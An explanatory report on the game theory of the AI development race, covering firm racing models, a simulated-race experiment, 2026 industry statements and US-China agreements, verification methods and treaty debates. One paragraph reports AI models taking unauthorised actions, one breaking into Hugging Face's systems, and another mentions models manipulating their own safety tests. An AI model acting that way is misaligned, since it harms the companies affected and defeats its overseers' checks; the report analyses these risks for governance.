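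Faster detection can do harm. Suppose, with the same numbers, that each firm puts the chance of a sensible rival at 8 per cent. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together at the start. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped that both wait, and the race never ends. If it takes less than about 0.6, a firm does better to stop first. Transparency therefore helps a firm that is willing to stop first, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to do so.

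Fudenberg and Koh note that these results change if the danger remains after development stops. A severe but constant danger would then not make firms stop, because they would face it either way. Only the additional danger from further progress would give them a reason to stop.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival in a repeated race. They paired participants online, asked each to play a company, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an expected length of nine. The player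 with more steps won 100 units, worth £2. Each round also paid the player on the left:

| | The other chooses Safe | The other chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner's risk of losing everything was proportional to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

A single round is a Deadlock game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players earn more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. The risk of losing everything can turn the whole race into a dilemma. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

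Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. A person's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict Unsafe choices either. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, as one would expect if people were playing something like tit for tat.

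Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in exploratory work after their predictions had failed. In their planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of a player's lead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by 21 per cent in one version of the analysis and 26 per cent in another, and only the 26 per cent result was significant. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

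The comparison between risk levels is also shaky. The researchers added the 10 per cent risk group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not significant.

The experiment has further limits as evidence about firms. People played briefly for a few pounds, and the setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A player who led by half a step won the whole prize, so one early Unsafe choice could win the race at little risk. The results give some support to the idea that people match a rival's carelessness, but they do not show whether companies would match each other's restraint when a disaster would hit them all.

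### What AI companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. Both men made their support conditional on what their rivals did, as players in a stag hunt would. But such statements are weak evidence of a firm's intentions. In these models a firm always gains when its rival slows down, so even one that intends to race has reason to endorse mutual restraint.

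On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the U.S. government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September, 1,386 had signed. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The statement does not commit any company to slow down, whether or not its rivals do. The signatories asked for the means to coordinate a slowdown, which could include ways to shorten the detection lag.

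Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for slower development in an essay in September, and that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, such public agreement could matter because it may change what each company expects the others to do. But voicing support does not itself slow development, and rivals can respond only to what a company does.

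Altman said OpenAI had to halt model training after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were meanwhile said to be working on more powerful models. Each company was reacting to its own models, not to a rival's restraint, so neither pause is evidence of reciprocity. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

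A company might also delay training to improve its security or safety work, whatever its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a firm that estimates that the hazard is above the upper cutoff may slow down alone, so such a delay would be better evidence of how the company judges the danger than of whether it would reciprocate. The evidence of reciprocity would be stronger if a company slowed down because a rival had, and was prepared to speed up again if the rival did.

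## Could the United States and China hold each other to an AI agreement?

Even if every American company slowed down, developers in China might not. An agreement between the two governments could cover developers in both countries, and the governments expect to keep meeting. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their officials negotiate over trade, computer chips and military crises between meetings. A state that cheated on AI might therefore face retaliation in another field. Political scientists call this linkage.

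### Punishing a breach through trade

The two governments already bargain over technology and trade together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a deal in which China promised to end its export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and its retaliation against American chip makers. By the Beijing summit of May 2026, the United States had eased controls on some AI chips and China had suspended its rare-earth controls until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments held an AI dialogue within their trade talks for the first time.

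A small addition to the grim trigger condition shows how linkage could help. Suppose that trade gives each side a benefit V in every round, and that a breach on AI ends it for good. The condition for cooperation becomes

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + V).

With Axelrod's payoffs and an assumed V of 2, linking the agreement to trade lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. If a breach also has a probability q of winning the AI race permanently, and the winner can keep the benefits of trade whatever the loser wants, the threshold is divided by 1 − q. Linkage then raises the value of q at which cooperation becomes impossible from 1/2 to 2/3, so trade penalties can offset a moderate chance of a permanent win but not a high one.

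A threat to cut off trade is credible only if the country making it would accept the resulting losses. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced AI chips to China if 15 per cent of the revenue went to the U.S. Treasury. A government that earns money from chip sales has a reason not to stop them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes looser chip controls to fear of trade disruption. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further curbs to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient, which may weaken later threats.

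A state tempted to cheat must also expect that complying would spare it the penalty. That is hard to promise when the United States and China punish each other for many other reasons. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies to ignore them, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If China expects new restrictions whatever it does about AI, the threat of restrictions gives it little reason to keep an AI agreement.

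### Could the loser still respond?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive victory. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. An attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

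If Fearon is right, q is lower than Aschenbrenner supposes and the loser of the race survives to respond, but it might still lack leverage. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over an illegal training run, so the realistic penalties are economic. Those penalties might not deter a state whose AI had made it much richer or able to do without its rival's exports. Linkage could therefore fail well before nuclear deterrence does.

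Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government that fears a disarming strike may attack its rival's AI programme first, even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller considers three ways to prevent this: protecting or hiding facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance, for example through transparency. Hiding facilities would make an AI agreement harder to verify, and retaliation is difficult when no one knows who was behind an act of sabotage or a cyberattack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

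### Why the two states might agree

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly make the most direct case for cooperation. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Under the payoffs discussed earlier, restraint is rational in a stag hunt if each side expects the other to hold back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, there must also be a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Their argument therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think the race is and how much each can see of what the other is doing.

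In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, starts from the second problem. She proposes that the two states set aside their disagreements over privacy, censorship and military use, and agree only on which catastrophes to prevent, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves. They would also choose warning signs in advance, and would slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own safety tests, and unusual increases in computing.

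Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Axelrod's framework suggests how likely detection might need to be. Suppose each round of cheating has a probability d of being exposed, after which the other side never cooperates again (grim trigger). With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile when w ≥ 1/(1 + d). At w = 0.9, a chance of exposure of about 11 per cent per round is enough. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the cheater never gets a decisive lead. Wagman's warning signs also differ in how easily a foreign government could see them. A jump in computing may show up in electricity use, but only people inside a company know how much of its research is done by AI.

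Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches cooperation only at the end of a series of games between the United States and China:

1. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other.
2. An AGI breakthrough may bring "wonder weapons", which make the rivalry less stable.
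3. Repeating the game strengthens the incentive to compete.
4. The possibility of a preemptive strike makes matters worse again.
5. Risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI build up over time, and this could make cooperation possible.

The third step's result is the opposite of what readers of Axelrod might expect. It does not refute him, because repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and because by that step Root has introduced weapons that could make a lead much more valuable.

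Cumulative risk could change the outcome. Suppose that each round of racing carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. As explained earlier, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10 per cent. One round falls below that threshold, but three rounds carry a combined risk of 14 per cent. A government that considers one round at a time may therefore race when it would prefer mutual restraint if it considered the combined risk. However, the cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, and two states could work together to keep AGI from others while still racing each other.

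Some experts doubt that slowing down would make the world safer. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither state knows how close the other is to AGI. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that haste is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Verification would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps and support the common standards that Brundage wants.

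### What can each side see?

Large data centres are hard to hide. A realistic assumption is that an AI chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as well as large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But 10,000 chips spread over ten sites need only 1.4 megawatts at each, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, analyses several possible agreements and how states could check compliance with them. Also in 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The researchers caution that developers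 have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

The main methods compare roughly as follows. The speeds are estimates, because no AI treaty has put the methods to the test.

| Method | What it could detect | Likely speed | How it could miss a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New data centres and power lines | Months, during construction | Small or disguised sites; new uses of old sites | In use |
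| Power monitoring | Unexplained electricity use or heat | Days to weeks | Private generators; training that looks like ordinary use | Technology exists, but no joint system |
| Chip records and inspections | Missing or diverted chips | Weeks to months, at the next count | Smuggling; unreported production; computing rented abroad | Export controls exist; a joint register is only proposed |
| Monitors on chips or networks | Large training runs | Hours to days | Undeclared chips; runs split into small parts | Mostly proposed |
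| Inspectors inside companies | Unreleased models and internal tests | Days to weeks, with full access | Models kept at another site | Some companies admit outside testers; inspection by a rival state is only proposed |
| Informants and spies | Secret projects of any kind | Unpredictable | Small, loyal teams | In use |

The hardest breach to catch is a training run inside a known data centre. It needs no new building, and its chips would be drawing power anyway to serve customers. Better algorithms also let a developer make progress without more chips. Only people inside the company or close monitoring of the computing could reveal such work.

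Close monitoring could also expose military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, say this risk puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, whereas military and civilian AI often work in the same way. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel would make military AI easier to monitor, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops more powerful models.

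Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say states can constrain development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Their view is most plausible for large new data centres and least plausible for work inside existing ones, at least until monitors on chips or networks are ready.

### How far ahead could a cheater get?

Suppose an agreement limits both states to half of full speed, and one of them secretly runs a faster project. That state's lead is the difference in speed multiplied by the time before the other side notices. The table gives the lead in months of full-speed work, using assumed speeds and detection times.

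| Speed of the secret project | Noticed after 1 month | Noticed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 of full speed, because it must stay small | 3 days | 18 days |
| Full speed | 15 days | 3 months |
| 3 times full speed, because AI does much of the research | 2.5 months | 15 months |

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive. If he is right, six months is soon enough to detect a small hidden project but dangerously late for one running at full speed. If AI greatly accelerates research, even one month may be too long. The limits on the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's example were also a matter of months.

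A stricter agreement also gives a cheater more to gain. If both states had promised to stop completely, a state secretly running a project at full speed would gain a six-month lead in six months, twice what it would gain under the half-speed agreement. But a complete halt may be easier to check, because any large training run would be a breach.

### The case against a treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They say China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else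 down because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification "almost impossible". The same model can draft a legal brief, plan a phishing attack and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. They would rather the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and skilled people.

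The worry about unequal compliance is serious, because a treaty needs more verification when only one side has independent courts. But the evidence for China's record is thin, since the paper's one concrete example is the decline of Lucent, an American telecommunications company. The paper's alternative, a strict export ban, faces the same difficulty as a treaty because the United States must find out where chips go and who rents computing. Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese access to American chips through cloud services. If officials can track chips and rented computing well enough to enforce a ban, they can also enforce part of a treaty.

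Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples show two different problems. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have saved the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg also complain that the United States often had to trust a deceptive Soviet Union to keep its word. An AI agreement would need both good inspection and a penalty prepared in advance.

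### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. States must first settle on one of many possible deals and then enforce it. If the deal will last, small differences in its terms matter for a long time, so each side has more reason to hold out for a better one.

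For example, suppose a deal is worth 10 points per round and one side is offered 4. It could refuse for one round, losing 4 points, and then get 6 in every later round. Holding out is worthwhile if w is above 2/3. At w = 0.9, the better terms add 18 points, compared with the 4 lost by refusing. But the other side may reason the same way, and then both wait and neither gets anything. Axelrod's tournaments leave out this problem because his game has only one way to cooperate.

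An AI agreement would involve this kind of dispute, since equal limits on speed would preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual one. Dodge and Hochberg fear instead that a slowdown would let China catch up. Cold War precedents may not reassure Beijing. When an American visitor brought up U.S.–Soviet nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

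Short, renewable agreements might lower the stakes of each negotiation. The two governments have used them for trade, extending their truce by only two months in September 2026. But each side has less to lose by cheating on an agreement that may soon lapse.

### What the two governments have agreed

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts one early, narrow agreement on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

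At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments, although the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), adds that the two sides agreed to improve communication between their militaries in a crisis. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

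On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

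Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened AI chip restrictions just before the meeting. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how this would work.

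None of these announced measures limits the speed of AI development or lets either state inspect the other's data centres. They are closer to the proposal in Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the two countries cooperate on containing AI incidents without slowing down. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent the kind of misreading that worried Axelrod, such as one country mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack. But it depends on each state reporting its own failures, and Zhang and Du point out that whoever discloses a failure bears the consequences and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.
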